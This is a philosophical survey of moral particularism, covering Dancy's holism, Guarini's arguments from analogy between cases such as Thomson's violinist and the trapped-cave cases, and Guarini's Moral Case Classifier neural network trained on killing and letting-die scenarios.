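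Berker sees two other ways out for particularists, both with drawbacks. They could accept that there is a finite rule for combining reasons and keep only their holism. They would then have to say what the rule was, for instance whether the right act is the one with the most support or any act with enough of it, and they distrust this sort of theorising. Or they could stop talking about individual reasons and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong, in a way that nobody can codify. Berker thinks this is closer to the spirit of particularism. A case base that stores only descriptions and verdicts also comes close to this view. But Dancy's arguments, from the worms to the drug that swaps red and blue, are all about what individual features contribute, so a particularist who gave up individual reasons could no longer use them.

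## Guarini's argument from similarity between cases

People often argue about what to do by pointing out that one situation is morally like another. A particularist who holds that only the whole situation makes an act right or wrong needs to explain how two situations can be more or less alike. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) doubted that even Dancy's version of particularism could explain this well. His 2013 paper in *Topoi* extends the argument and separates Dancy's position from more radical ones.

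### The violinist

Judith Thomson's 1971 article on abortion contains a famous argument by analogy. In it, you wake up in hospital connected to a well-known violinist. A society of music lovers has kidnapped you because the violinist needs your kidneys to filter his blood for the next nine months, and he will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson grants for the sake of argument that the fetus is a person. She argues that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may also end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, because in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. Some people object that you would only be letting the violinist die, whereas abortion kills the fetus, but Thomson thinks the cases are still similar enough to deserve the same verdict.

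In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) tries to explain what happens when Thomson's argument changes someone's mind about abortion, without taking a position on abortion himself. Suppose a man believes that you may disconnect yourself from the violinist and that abortion after rape is wrong, and then comes to see the two cases as morally alike. Guarini says the man's position is incoherent, because he treats the cases differently but can't name a difference that would justify this. Guarini doesn't think the man has contradicted himself, because the man has never asserted and denied the same thing.

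The man could remove the incoherence by accepting abortion after rape, by deciding that you have to stay connected to the violinist, or by deciding that the difference between killing and allowing to die matters after all. The similarity alone does not determine which he should choose. Two people arguing can start from whichever case they agree on. Guarini suggests that for someone thinking alone, the choice may depend on other cases. If abortion after rape is more like the acts the man permits than those he condemns, he may revise his view of abortion and keep his view of the violinist.

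### Whether an analogy needs a rule

One explanation is that the man changed his mind because the violinist case drew his attention to a rule he already accepted, perhaps that nobody has to keep alive a person whom someone else has made dependent on them against their will. The rule and the facts together entail the same verdict in both cases. The legal scholar Scott Brewer held a similar view in 1996. He could not see what would make two cases similar if people did not deduce the verdicts from a common rule, and he called theorists who deny that analogies involve deduction "mystics".

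Brewer had a good reason to ask, because any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways. For example, neither you nor the pregnant woman is identical to one fish, two fish, three fish, and so on. We can generate infinitely many differences in a similar way. Something has to separate the similarities that matter from the rest, and a rule would do this. In *Justifying Particular Reasoning in a Legal Context*, Wu uses Brewer's account of analogy to explain Neil MacCormick's thesis that a justified legal decision about a particular case has to be universalizable, meaning it must hold for any other case of the same kind.

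Guarini agrees that comparing cases requires general constraints on relevance, but he doesn't think they have to be total standards. Guarini (2004) had already defended this view against Bruce Waller, who holds that analogies in ethics and law are deductive. Alhambra (2023), in *A Particularist Approach to Arguments by Analogy*, reports two of Guarini's objections. One is that analogies can be stronger or weaker, depending on how alike the cases are, whereas a deduction either works or does not. The other is that if an analogy brings out a principle both people already share, as Waller thinks, it is hard to see how it could persuade anyone.

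Monroe Beardsley, who defended the deductive view, acknowledged a further difficulty with it. Once someone has stated the rule, he wrote, "we can throw away the rest of the analogy", so Thomson would not need the violinist. Fabio Shecaira avoids this difficulty by dividing the argument into two steps. First, the verdict about the violinist supports the rule, because the rule is the best reason for accepting that verdict. Then the rule entails the verdict about abortion.

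Shecaira's is the best deductive account, but, as Trudy Govier found with such accounts generally, the rule is usually less plausible than the conclusion. If someone leaves a baby on your doorstep in a snowstorm, they have made the baby dependent on you against your will, and you still have to take it in. So the rule I suggested for the violinist is false, but you can reject it and still think that you may disconnect yourself. Waller expects people to refine their rules when such cases come up. This is sensible, but it means that they judge the new case before they have the right rule.

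Guarini also points out that many researchers in artificial intelligence and law model the similarity of cases without deducing verdicts from rules, and that their programs are not mystical. He suggests that contributory standards determine which similarities matter. The violinist and pregnancy cases are alike because in both someone gains freedom from a burden that another person imposed, which counts in favour of the act. They differ because only one involves killing, which counts against it. Each standard is a respect in which cases can be alike or different, so cases can be more or less similar overall. Because the standards are of the weak kind, nobody can deduce the verdict from them alone.

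### Standards short enough to use

"Killing counts against an act" is a short sentence, but a complete statement of the conditions under which it holds may be long. Guarini calls a claim or a list of conditions surveyable if a person can use it as a premise in practical reasoning. A principle that filled 1,000 volumes of an encyclopaedia would not be surveyable, and in 2010 he suspected that even one volume would be too long. The limit depends on human brains, and he accepts that evolution or implants might change it.

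This limit applies only to conscious reasoning. The Debian 4.0 operating system contains more than 200 million lines of code, which by Guarini's calculation would also fill about 1,000 volumes, and computers run it without difficulty. A rule that is useless to a person giving reasons might therefore be useful to a program. Such a rule might also operate unconsciously in people, though Guarini doesn't claim that any does.

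The *Topoi* paper distinguishes two lists that might be too long. The first contains the enablers and disablers for a feature, and the second contains its intensifiers and attenuators. Planning shows why the second could be very long. If a bank robber plans in detail how to kill the tellers, even if they offer no resistance, the planning seems to make the killings worse. But if officers defending their country in a just war plan how to kill invading soldiers within the laws of war, the planning may make the killing less bad by keeping it from getting out of hand. Guarini accepts that not everyone will share these judgements. If the judgements are right, the same condition can be an intensifier in one context and an attenuator in another, and it may be impossible to list all such effects.

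This would not threaten a weak contributory standard, on which killing simply counts against an act, as it does in both the bank and the war. An endless list of enablers and disablers would be more serious. We could then say only that killing sometimes counts against an act and sometimes does not, which would not help someone decide what to do. Guarini allows that there might still be a true principle about killing, but he reserves "standard" for something people can use.

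Like Väyrynen's principle about promises, Guarini's standards can mention disablers, so they allow a feature to lose all its relevance. In a note to the 2010 paper, he also allows conditions under which killing would count in favour of an act. He says that his arguments would still work if someone could state these conditions briefly and without moral terms. He and Dancy therefore don't disagree about whether relevance can vary.

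### The isolation test

In the isolation test, we try to find out which way a feature counts by imagining that it is the only relevant feature and asking which way it would count then. The test is close to the isolation conception of reasons that Berker discusses. Dancy objects that the test's question makes no sense. Ben's promise gives him a reason to fix Ann's bike only if he is able to fix it. His ability is therefore relevant, so setting aside everything relevant except the promise means setting aside whether he can fix the bike. Without that information, we cannot say whether the promise counts.

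Guarini accepts the objection and changes the test so that we set aside the other features that count for or against the act, but keep the enablers and disablers. In Ben's case, we keep the facts that he is able to fix the bike and that nobody threatened him, and set aside his daughter's broken arm. The promise then counts in favour of fixing the bike.

This works only if we can sort the other features into those we keep and those we set aside. If a feature both counts against the act and stops the promise from counting, we would have to keep it and also set it aside. Guarini concludes that, to a first approximation, features that count for or against acts may not also enable or disable one another. They may still strengthen or weaken one another. If someone kills to defend her own life, for example, that purpose counts in favour of the act and may also make the killing count less heavily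 against it.

Guarini says that the restriction does not obviously make contributory standards less useful. But suppose Ben had freely promised Ann's brother to help him rob a neighbour. The harm to the neighbour is a reason not to help. Many people would say it is also why the promise gives Ben no reason to help, which would make the harm both a reason and a disabler. Guarini could answer that the disabler is the wrongness of robbery, not the harm, but the harm is a large part of what makes the robbery wrong. His 2010 paper mentions that considerations of justice may be among the enabling conditions for a principle about mercy. Since justice presumably also counts for and against acts directly, the restriction seems to exclude this possibility. The repaired test is an improvement, but it leaves out some of the most common ways promises fail to bind.

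### Three kinds of holism

In *Ethics Without Principles*, Dancy distinguishes extreme holism, the claim that no feature is a reason except in a context, from moderate holism. He holds the moderate view, which allows a feature to have a default valence that other features of the context can reverse or annul. Guarini thinks the extreme claim can mean two things, and he calls the stronger one ultra holism. His example is a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden that someone has imposed on her.

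- Ultra holism: killing-to-gain-freedom counts for or against the act as an indivisible whole, and its parts contribute nothing separately.
- Extreme holism: the killing and the gain of freedom each count in some direction in this case, but neither has any default direction that it brings to the case.
- Moderate holism: each has a default direction, and the context may change it.

Guarini objects that ultra holism leaves no respects in which cases could be more or less alike. If we drew cases as points, with distance representing dissimilarity, every point would be equally far from every other. Someone who had learned the verdicts on a thousand cases would therefore have no reason to use one rather than another to judge a new case.

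An ultra holist could reply that cases can still have similar descriptions, even if no part of a description makes a separate moral contribution. But shared phrases are a poor guide to moral similarity. "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" and "Jill kills Jack to make money" differ in only one phrase. To know that this phrase is the important one, we have to treat it as making a difference of its own, so Guarini's objection seems right.

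Guarini's argument against extreme holism is about learning. Suppose someone has learned two cases. In one, a person kills in self-defence, and the killing counts against the act. In the other, a person lets somebody die to save many others, and saving them counts in favour. In a new case, a person kills someone to save many others. The learner would naturally expect the killing to count against the act again and the saving of lives to count in favour. This expectation relies on default directions, which extreme holism says do not exist. Without them, Guarini thinks, the learner would have to store a verdict for every case separately and could not judge a new one.

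Guarini is right that a learner needs more than a collection of separate verdicts, but it doesn't quite follow that she must learn a default direction for each feature. A driver who has watched the traffic in Britain and in France knows which side to keep to on a new road in either country. Keeping left has no default direction, since it is right in Britain and wrong in France, and being in France doesn't count for or against anything by itself. The driver has still learned something general, which is how the two features work in combination.

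Neither argument applies to Dancy's own position. Guarini acknowledges this and suggests that Dancy introduced default reasons partly because he saw the problem of new cases. Guarini's separate criticism of moderate holism concerns how to recognise a default reason.

### Three ways out of a cave

In Guarini's three cases, a large man accidentally gets stuck in the only exit of a cave, trapping many people inside. Everyone else is saved each time. In the first case, the others can save themselves only by killing him, and they do. In the second, they gravely wound him while removing him from the exit, but he survives. In the third, they ask him to exert himself a little, he does, and nobody is hurt.

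Guarini thinks the killing is morally more like the wounding than like the asking. One sign is how people could argue about the killing. If someone were unsure whether the killing was permissible but accepted that the wounding was, we might make progress by starting from the wounding. It would be almost perverse to argue that killing the man is permissible because asking him to make an effort is.

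The table shows how Guarini explains this, and what would happen if saving many lives stopped the killing from counting.

| What happens to the man | If killing keeps its force | If saving lives disables the killing |
|---|---|---|
| He is dead | Something counts against the act, though less than the lives saved | Nothing counts against it |
| He has grave wounds | Something counts against the act, though less than the lives saved | Something counts against the act, though less than the lives saved |
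| He has made an effort | Nothing counts against it | Nothing counts against it |

In the last column, the killing resembles the asking, which seems wrong. Someone might say that saving lives disables the wounding as well, but then all three cases would be alike, which is no better. And if the killing reversed and counted in favour of the act, it would be even harder to explain why it resembles the wounding. So the killing probably still counts against the act, even if the act is permissible overall. (When Guarini restates this point he writes "impermissible" for the overall verdict, which must be a slip for "permissible".)

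The argument is convincing about the cave. It also fits the test of whether anyone is still owed anything, since the survivors owe the wounded man medical care and the dead man's family at least an apology, but they owe the man who made an effort only their thanks. Still, a moderate holist can accept all of this. She holds that a default direction can change, not that it changes whenever there is a strong reason on the other side, so she can say that killing keeps its default direction in the cave.

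The same method also supports the claim that a feature can sometimes lose all its force. Suppose Ben spends Saturday on the sofa after making his promise under threat. We can compare this with a case where he breaks a free promise to take his daughter to hospital, and with one where he stays on the sofa having promised nothing. The forced promise seems much more like no promise than like the free promise he broke. By Guarini's reasoning, this is evidence that the threat has disabled the promise. He can accept this, because his contributory standards allow disablers. Comparing cases is therefore a useful test of whether a feature has lost its force in a particular case, but it does not settle whether holism is true.

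Guarini's argument also depends on a moral judgement, because he relies on his own sense of which cases are alike and expects the reader to share it. Someone who is convinced that saving lives disables the killing as a reason against the act might say that the killing and the wounding look alike only because both are bloody. That reply would be strange in the cave case, but people disagree more about cases like the violinist.

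### Dancy's explanation test

Dancy's way of recognising a default reason relies on the same idea as Väyrynen's contrast between pain and the colour of shoelaces. We need a special explanation only if killing doesn't count against an act.

Guarini thinks that this test can give the wrong result. If we were told only that Jill killed Jack and that this was permissible, most of us would ask why. If the answer is that she did it to save her own life and the lives of others, we know why the act was permissible, but not whether the fact that it was a killing still counted against it. When Guarini suggests to colleagues that it does still count in such cases, they often press him to explain why, and he has to give them something like the cave cases. So a default reason can need an explanation even when it behaves in its default way, contrary to the test.

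I think this confuses a reason to believe that a feature counts with an explanation of what makes it count. Someone who sees a helium balloon rise may need an argument before she believes that gravity is pulling it down, but that doesn't make the balloon an exception to gravity. Guarini's colleagues similarly want a reason to believe that the killing still counts. Dancy's test concerns what makes a feature count or fail to count, and he can say that nothing special makes the killing count in the cave.

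Guarini's criticism is stronger if we take the test as a practical method. To use the test, we first have to know whether a feature is counting in its usual way, which is what people disagree about in the cave case. The test may therefore describe default reasons correctly but be of little help in finding them.

### Particularist accounts of analogy

Alhambra defends particularism about arguments by analogy, which he defines as the view that such arguments don't need a universal principle to support their conclusions. He thinks they compare arguments more than things. One of his examples comes from a 2021 newspaper report about the removal of a statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee in Virginia. A woman who lived nearby said that reusing its base would be like having to paint over someone else's bad painting. In both cases the conclusion is that it would be better to start again,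 and the reason supports it in the same way, even though a base is not much like a canvas.

Some analogies compare how reasons weigh against each other. In 1990 the columnist William Safire compared negotiating with Saddam Hussein to negotiating with Hitler. In each case, a deal would protect some people for the moment, but Safire thought this mattered less than the danger to many more people later. Thomson's argument is probably of this kind, since it weighs one person's need to use another's body against the other person's claim to be free.

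On Alhambra's account, we criticise an analogy by looking for a relevant difference between the cases. The difference might stop the reason from counting in one of them, or change how the reasons weigh against each other. The objection that abortion kills, while disconnecting yourself only allows someone to die, is an attempt to show the second kind of difference. We can discuss whether it succeeds without first stating a rule that covers both cases. If the analogy survives criticism, we may use it to support a rule, so Alhambra calls such rules by-products of good analogies.

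Guarini's best example is the dispute over marital rape in the United States in the 1970s, when the law did not count sexual assault within marriage as rape. Reformers compared it with assaults that everyone accepted as rape. Their opponents replied, among other things, that a wife had consented by marrying and that the psychological harm was smaller. The reformers answered that treating marriage as consent was incompatible with equality, and that studies showed the harm was not smaller. They could not have started from the rule that rape includes sexual assault within marriage, because they were trying to establish that rule.

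This argument is good against Brewer but weaker against Guarini. In a note, Alhambra concedes that the rules we get from analogies must be contributory standards that allow exceptions. Otherwise a single counterexample to the rule would also refute the analogy. He and Guarini therefore disagree mainly about whether the standards or the comparisons come first. Alhambra also sets aside the psychology of analogy and leaves the relevance of a difference open to further discussion. That is reasonable in an account of argument, but Guarini also wants to know how people come to recognise relevant differences.

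In *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Smith (2006) considers an answer Dancy gives. Suppose two architects each designed a house and a block of flats. Are the two houses more alike than the two blocks of flats? We could list every similarity within each pair and still not know, because some similarities matter more than others and the list doesn't show which. Dancy says there is no method for deciding this. It takes judgement, but he thinks this judgement can give us knowledge, and that we recognise moral reasons in a similar way.

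Smith uses the comparison to answer the worry that particularists can only look at the case in front of them. Dancy warned in 1993 against "looking away" from the present case to fit a verdict to earlier ones. But he accepts that two people who disagree can make progress by each bringing up situations that are like the present one in some ways and different in others. Smith adds that similarities are themselves holistic, so one that matters in one comparison may not matter in another. *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases* (2016) uses John Dewey's analysis of imagination to explain how people learn from invented cases, and presents this account as compatible with Dancy's particularism.

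A particularist can therefore use the violinist and the cave cases as freely as Guarini does. It is less clear what makes a judgement of similarity correct. Smith takes an answer from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that such a judgement is about the world only if the speaker would withdraw it when she could not get others to see things her way. This may work for buildings, but people who disagree about abortion often disagree about whether it is like disconnecting the violinist, and neither side thinks it should withdraw its judgement because the other is not persuaded. Smith admits that particularists still need a fuller account of moral judgement.

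### How long the list of conditions is

Dancy and Guarini agree that features usually count in a certain direction and that context can change this. Guarini thinks a default reason differs from a contributory standard mainly in whether we can briefly state the conditions under which a feature keeps its direction. Dancy thinks nobody can write a usable list of these conditions for a default reason. A contributory standard comes with such a list, at least approximately. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling defended a similar view in 2000, writing that a principle's list of conditions "is not open-ended, and it is knowable in advance" (quoted in Lovas, *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism*, 2007).

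The *Topoi* paper assumes, without showing, that such lists exist. The notes to the 2010 paper give some reasons for doubt. Habib may promise to take Jasmine to a parade because he is her father, while a stranger who hasn't asked her parents may not. Which promises we may make depends on our relationships, our work and the promises we have already made, so Guarini does not find it obvious that any surveyable total standard could describe them all in non-moral terms. He expects a contributory standard for promising to mention duress and whatever is otherwise morally impermissible. This keeps the list short, as the word "innocuous" did for Cullity's condition on enjoyment, but it has the same drawback for anyone who does not already know what is permissible.

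Killing is a better example for Guarini. One objection is that only the killing of blameless people counts against an act, and "blameless" is a moral word that is hard to replace. Guarini answers with one of Dancy's own distinctions. Blamelessness may be an intensifier, which makes killing worse, and then the standard need not mention it. He adds that there is some evidence for a standard without moral qualifications if the bare fact of killing a human being helps to explain which cases are alike, whether or not the victim was blameless or the act was permissible overall. The cave cases are a small part of this evidence, since the man in the exit has done nothing wrong. But we can infer little about promising from a standard that works for killing, because disablers are much more common in promising.

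Guarini also considers what would follow if the lists turned out to be too long. Suppose a mathematical description of moral cases, as points in a space, showed that some features tend strongly to count in one direction. Suppose too that nobody could learn to judge cases without such tendencies, but that their conditions were too complicated to state in ordinary language. He thinks the truth would then lie somewhere between generalism and particularism. The tendencies would be general and necessary, which favours generalism, but nobody could use them as premises, which favours particularism. He says he has not shown any of this to be true, and that there is no reason to think it true of the small network he trained on moral cases.

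## Guarini's neural networks trained on moral cases

Guarini uses computer simulations to examine how someone who has encountered a limited number of moral cases can judge new ones. His arguments about the violinist and the cave address a different part of the dispute.

### Learning right from wrong without principles

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised the problem for particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They give an example of how non-moral information changes a moral judgement. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We then hear that she had to break it to save a life, and decide she was right. Later we hear that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our first judgement.

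People can't have learned a separate verdict for every such combination of facts. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, reconstructs an argument based on this point. Human minds are limited, but anyone who understands "right" and "wrong" can apply the words to indefinitely many new acts. They couldn't do this unless right acts shared some feature that a learner could pick up and that we could describe without moral words. Particularists who think that morality is shapeless deny that right acts share any such feature, so they seem to imply that nobody could learn what "right" means. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that a word applies to a thing because of how the thing is. Tsu had tried to rebut this charge in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012).

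In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy replies to critics who say that we acquire moral concepts from instances, and that the instances must be similar in ways only a generalist can accept. He argues that this inference is unsound. Guarini reports that Dancy suggested looking at neural networks in answer to this challenge. A network follows rules of a sort, such as the formula for adjusting its connections, but none of them is a moral rule. Particularists need some account like this because, as Nate Jackson points out in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, they reject the view that moral education is mainly a matter of knowing and applying rules.

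Even a very successful network could not show that right acts have nothing in common. A trained network turns descriptions into verdicts by a fixed calculation, which someone could write out as a long formula linking non-moral features to verdicts. At most, the network would show that a learner can judge cases without using the formula as a premise, or even knowing that it exists. This would still help Dancy, because his particularism denies that moral judgement depends on principles but does not deny that a pattern exists.

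### The first networks and changing one's mind

In 2005, Guarini took up Dancy's suggestion by training neural networks on a small set of cases in which one person kills another or allows another to die. He wanted to understand how people reason, rather than to build a well-behaved machine. His chapter *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) does mention robots for elder care and for the military as practical reasons to program ethics into computers.

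Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that a network might classify cases in a non-trivial way without moral principles, but that reclassification was "more problematic".

People often test and revise their verdicts with contrast cases, which are alike in every respect but one. Suppose a man thinks that Jill may let Jack die to escape a burden that others have forced on her, but that she may not kill him to escape the same burden. The cases differ only in whether Jill kills Jack or lets him die, so the man should change one of his verdicts unless that difference matters enough here to justify both.

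A network that has learned both verdicts will keep producing both. It has no part that compares the two cases, finds the difference and assesses whether it is large enough. A programmer can retrain it with a new label, but then the programmer has reclassified the case. This doesn't explain how a person comes to see a reason for changing the label, which seems to depend on a general thought, such as that killing counts against an act. Guarini had already concluded in 2005 that particularists may underestimate certain kinds of principle.

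Particularists can reply that the man only needs a thought about this pair of cases. Holism also gives them a reason to distrust contrast cases, because replacing one feature may alter what the others contribute. A pair of contrasting cases then shows only what killing contributes alongside an imposed burden. This is a good reason to be careful about generalising, but someone who revises a verdict in this way has still singled out the killing and considered what it contributes.

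Guarini also argues that nobody revises a verdict by consciously checking it against everything else they believe. With only 100 cases, there are a million possible comparisons of the form "the first case is more like the second than the third". Testing them all for consistency with a truth table would take 2 to the power of 1,000,000 steps. This figure exaggerates the difficulty for a computer, which could quickly check whether the comparisons contain a cycle, but no person could do this by reflection. Guarini concludes that people revise their views locally, by looking at a few cases and citing the similarities and differences that matter.

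### How the Moral Case Classifier works

Guarini's later work uses a network he calls the Moral Case Classifier, or MCC. It has 57 units, each of which holds a number.

| Units | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | Take in one phrase, coded as a list of eight numbers |
| Hidden | 24 | Combine the new phrase with what came before |
| Context | 24 | Keep a copy of the hidden values until the next phrase arrives |
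| Output | 1 | Gives the verdict: 1 for permissible, −1 for impermissible |

Every case involves two people, Jack and Jill, and one of two actions, killing or allowing to die. A case can also include motives and consequences, which Guarini chose from lists of six and eight respectively. "Jill kills Jack to make money" has the label −1, and so does a case in which Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge. A case in which Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and saves many innocent lives, has the label 1.

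The network takes in a case one phrase at a time:

1. The numbers for "Jill" enter the input units and produce a pattern of values in the hidden units.
2. The context units copy this pattern.
3. The numbers for "kills" enter, and the hidden units combine them with the copied pattern.
4. The same happens with "Jack" and with each motive and consequence, until the hidden units hold a representation of the whole case.
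5. The output unit turns this representation into a verdict.

During training, a program compares the output with the label and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. In the most recent simulations, Guarini trained the MCC on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Allowing any combination of the 14 motives and consequences would give more than 65,000 possible cases, though many would be absurd. The 59 training cases are a very small fraction of these, and a network that had only memorised them could not handle the rest.

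Guarini trained the networks in two ways. In straight training, the target stays at zero until the whole case has arrived. In subcase training, the network gets target verdicts while the case is still arriving, so the target may be −1 partway through and 1 at the end. This resembles the story of the broken promise, in which each new fact changes our judgement. Some networks that could not learn by straight training learned by subcase training, which was always faster when both methods worked. Guarini used subcase training for all the simulations he went on to analyse.

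### Distances between cases

The 24 hidden values for each case are its coordinates in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini treats the arrangement of the MCC's 326 cases in this space as a similarity space, in which cases that are farther apart are less alike. He gave the network no information about which cases were alike, so the arrangement was a by-product of learning the verdicts. He thinks children may also learn moral similarities as a by-product, because they recognise them although adults rarely explain in detail which cases are alike.

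Nobody can look at 24 dimensions, so Guarini used a standard technique called principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, which is the first principal component. It then finds the direction at right angles to this that has the most remaining spread, and so on. (He drew the first 14 components by turning each case into a coloured cone, whose position, height, width, tilt and two colours all carried information.)

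The first component separated the verdicts cleanly, with impermissible cases to the right of zero and permissible ones to the left. This is not very surprising, because training pushed the hidden units to keep the two groups apart. More interestingly, phrases describing killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case to the right, while phrases describing self-defence, relief of extreme suffering or freedom from an imposed burden generally moved it to the left.

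To measure how close a case is to a whole group, Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how spread out the group is. If *x* is the case, *μ* the centre of the group and *S* its covariance matrix (a table of how much the points vary in each direction and how the directions vary together), the distance is

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)].

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations between the case and the centre. In an invented example, a case is at position 7 on a line.

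| | Permissible group | Impermissible group |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary distance from the case | 7 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the case | 1.75 | 3 |

The case is nearer to the centre of the impermissible group by ordinary distance, but nearer to the permissible group by Mahalanobis distance. It would be an unusual member of the tightly packed impermissible group, but not of the looser permissible one.

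Guarini is not committed to this measure. He chose it partly because it does not require the points to follow a normal distribution, and he knew of no research on which measure fits people's judgements of moral similarity. Some psychologists doubt that distances can capture analogy at all. Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner object that a single number hides the respects in which two things are alike. Guarini answers that the separate components preserve some of these respects. Distance is also the same in both directions, whereas calling a butcher a surgeon is very different from calling a surgeon a butcher. Guarini answers that in moral argument the direction may come from elsewhere, such as from which case two people already agree about.

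### Killing to escape an imposed burden

Guarini chose the labels to match the views of someone who accepts Thomson's verdict about the violinist but condemns abortion after rape. He labelled letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. The training set contained four cases of each kind, and the test set contained 33 of each. The network classified all of them as intended.

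Guarini then looked closely at one of the killing cases, in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. He compared this to aborting a very difficult pregnancy that resulted from rape. The network classified the case as impermissible, and it was on the impermissible side of the first component. But by Mahalanobis distance it was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

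This is interesting because it resembles the state of mind of someone whom Thomson's argument is about to persuade.

Guarini explains the result with weak contributory standards:

- In the connections leading to the hidden units, killing counts against the act and freedom from the burden counts in favour, and the freedom outweighs the killing.
- In the connections leading to the output, both features keep their directions but their strengths change, so that the killing outweighs the freedom.

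He considers two other explanations. One is that killing counts in favour of the act and freedom counts against it. He rules this out by giving the network the bare case "Jill kills Jack", which came out impermissible. He also replaced the action with a blank, a list of numbers that the network had never met, and left in the freedom from an imposed burden. That came out permissible. (When he lists the possible explanations, Guarini gives the verdict on the killing as permissible, but his results and his own explanation show that it was impermissible.)

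These two tests are useful but not conclusive. Guarini says he never directly trained the network on bare killings, but subcase training gives it targets for incomplete cases, so it may have learned something close to this. An unfamiliar list of numbers also still affects the hidden units, so it is not really a blank. Repeating the test with many lists would show whether the freedom or the particular numbers produced the verdict.

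The remaining explanation is ultra holism, which treats killing-to-gain-freedom as an indivisible whole. Guarini's best evidence against it is the regular pattern across cases. Adding a killing reliably moves a case one way, and adding freedom from a burden moves it the other way. Among permissible cases, freedom from a burden and the saving of many innocent lives each go with a high value on the fifth component, and cases with both have even higher values. This pattern would be very odd if the combinations were indivisible wholes. Guarini seems right that ultra holism describes the MCC badly, but this doesn't count against Dancy, who also rejects ultra holism and can describe the same pattern as features having default directions.

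Guarini's claim that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units is less secure. The hidden units don't produce a verdict, so "outweighs" can only mean that the case is closer to one group than to the other, which depends on how we measure distance. On the first component, which also describes the hidden units, the case is on the impermissible side. As the invented example shows, a case can also be nearer to the permissible group by Mahalanobis distance just because that group is more spread out. Guarini accepts that another measure might give different results, and replies that contributory standards are compatible with many measures. That is true, but the evidence for those standards then comes from how features change the positions of cases, and the surprising position of this one killing adds little.

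He also considers the objection that the result merely reflects how often certain phrases appeared in the training set. He replies that freedom from an imposed burden appeared four times with killing and four times with allowing to die. This answers the objection for the burden itself. But the killing he examined also involves the nine months in bed and the invasion of privacy, and in the book chapter Guarini explains its position by saying that many training cases with these features were permissible. So the case tests more than killing against freedom from a burden. He gives distances only for this killing, whereas the verdicts cover all 37, so we can't safely assume that the others are also closer to the permissible cases.

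### Where the structure comes from

The MCC learned from Guarini's own labels. A trainer who thought revenge justified killing would probably get a network in which revenge moved cases towards the permissible side. The directions Guarini found therefore reflect his verdicts and whatever the network added in generalising from them, and are not independent evidence about whether killing really counts against an act.

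Guarini also chose the phrases. His descriptions mention self-defence but leave out irrelevant details such as Jack's shoelaces, so the network doesn't have to pick out what matters. Some of the phrases already contain a moral judgement, such as "innocent" and perhaps "imposed". Guarini admits that he gave the MCC the features he expected it to use. Much of what particularists mean by moral sensitivity is the ability to notice morally relevant features, so the simulation leaves out the part of moral judgement they care about most.

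Subcase training may also have shaped the result. It shows the network the verdict before and after a phrase is added, which is close to teaching it what each phrase contributes. Where straight training also works, comparing the hidden units of networks trained each way would show how much of the orderly structure depends on the method. The advantage of subcase training suggests that learning from parts of cases is easier than learning only from whole ones, but this applies to small networks of this type, and people might learn differently.

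The MCC also cannot show that features never reverse. Networks with hidden units can learn verdicts in which a feature counts for an act in one context and against it in another. The standard example, called exclusive-or, has the same structure as the driving rules in Britain and France. If Guarini had used labels on which killing sometimes counted in favour of an act, a network might have learned those too. A better test of what learners need would compare how many examples a network requires when features keep their directions and when they often reverse. If reversals made learning much harder, Guarini's claim that learners rely on general tendencies would have better support than the MCC gives it.

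Guarini calls the paper largely speculative. He says that the MCC's network of 57 units is not biologically plausible, that more than one network is almost certainly at work in people, and that he has not yet analysed whether some of the features also strengthen or weaken others.

Guarini defends simple models against the charge that they are useless to philosophers. He argues that what people ought to do depends partly on what they can do, so facts about how reasoning works can limit what we should demand of it. He compares clinical trials, where discoveries about placebo effects and researchers' bias led to better methods before anyone had a complete account of either. He adds that a program is precise enough to be clearly wrong, unlike a vague claim that ideas should "fit together". This is a good defence of building the MCC, because Dancy's suggestion was about what some system could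 do, and a toy system can support such a claim. The MCC shows that a network can extend verdicts to new combinations of familiar features without being given a moral rule, but it can't show that people do the same, or what moral reasons are.

### Learning a new moral concept

Guarini illustrates a further difficulty with two cases, "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewy". The descriptions share no phrase, so a network like the MCC would have no basis for treating them as alike, beyond giving both the same verdict. A person can see that both violate someone's autonomy, the ability to live a self-directed life.

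Suppose a woman knows that rape and slavery are wrong but has never learned the concept of autonomy. When she learns it, the two wrongs may suddenly seem much more alike, and other cases may look different too. The MCC could reproduce this change only by retraining on new descriptions of all the relevant cases. Guarini doubts that this is psychologically realistic, because retraining is slow and people's views can change in a moment.

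Guarini suggests adding a second system that infers what a case description leaves out. Once the second system had learned about autonomy, it could add "violates autonomy" to a description before passing the case to the MCC. The MCC would then need training on only a handful of cases that mention autonomy. Guarini stresses that it is uncertain whether this would work quickly. He doesn't discuss the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which networks trained only on new examples often lose what they learned from old ones.

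His proposal also assumes that people first decide whether an act violates autonomy and then judge it. Guarini recognises that the judgement may also influence the decision about autonomy. Someone who already thinks that a parent acted wrongly in reading a teenager's diary may be quicker to call it a violation of autonomy. If so, no separate system could supply the relevant features in advance, and he accepts that a much more elaborate model would be needed.

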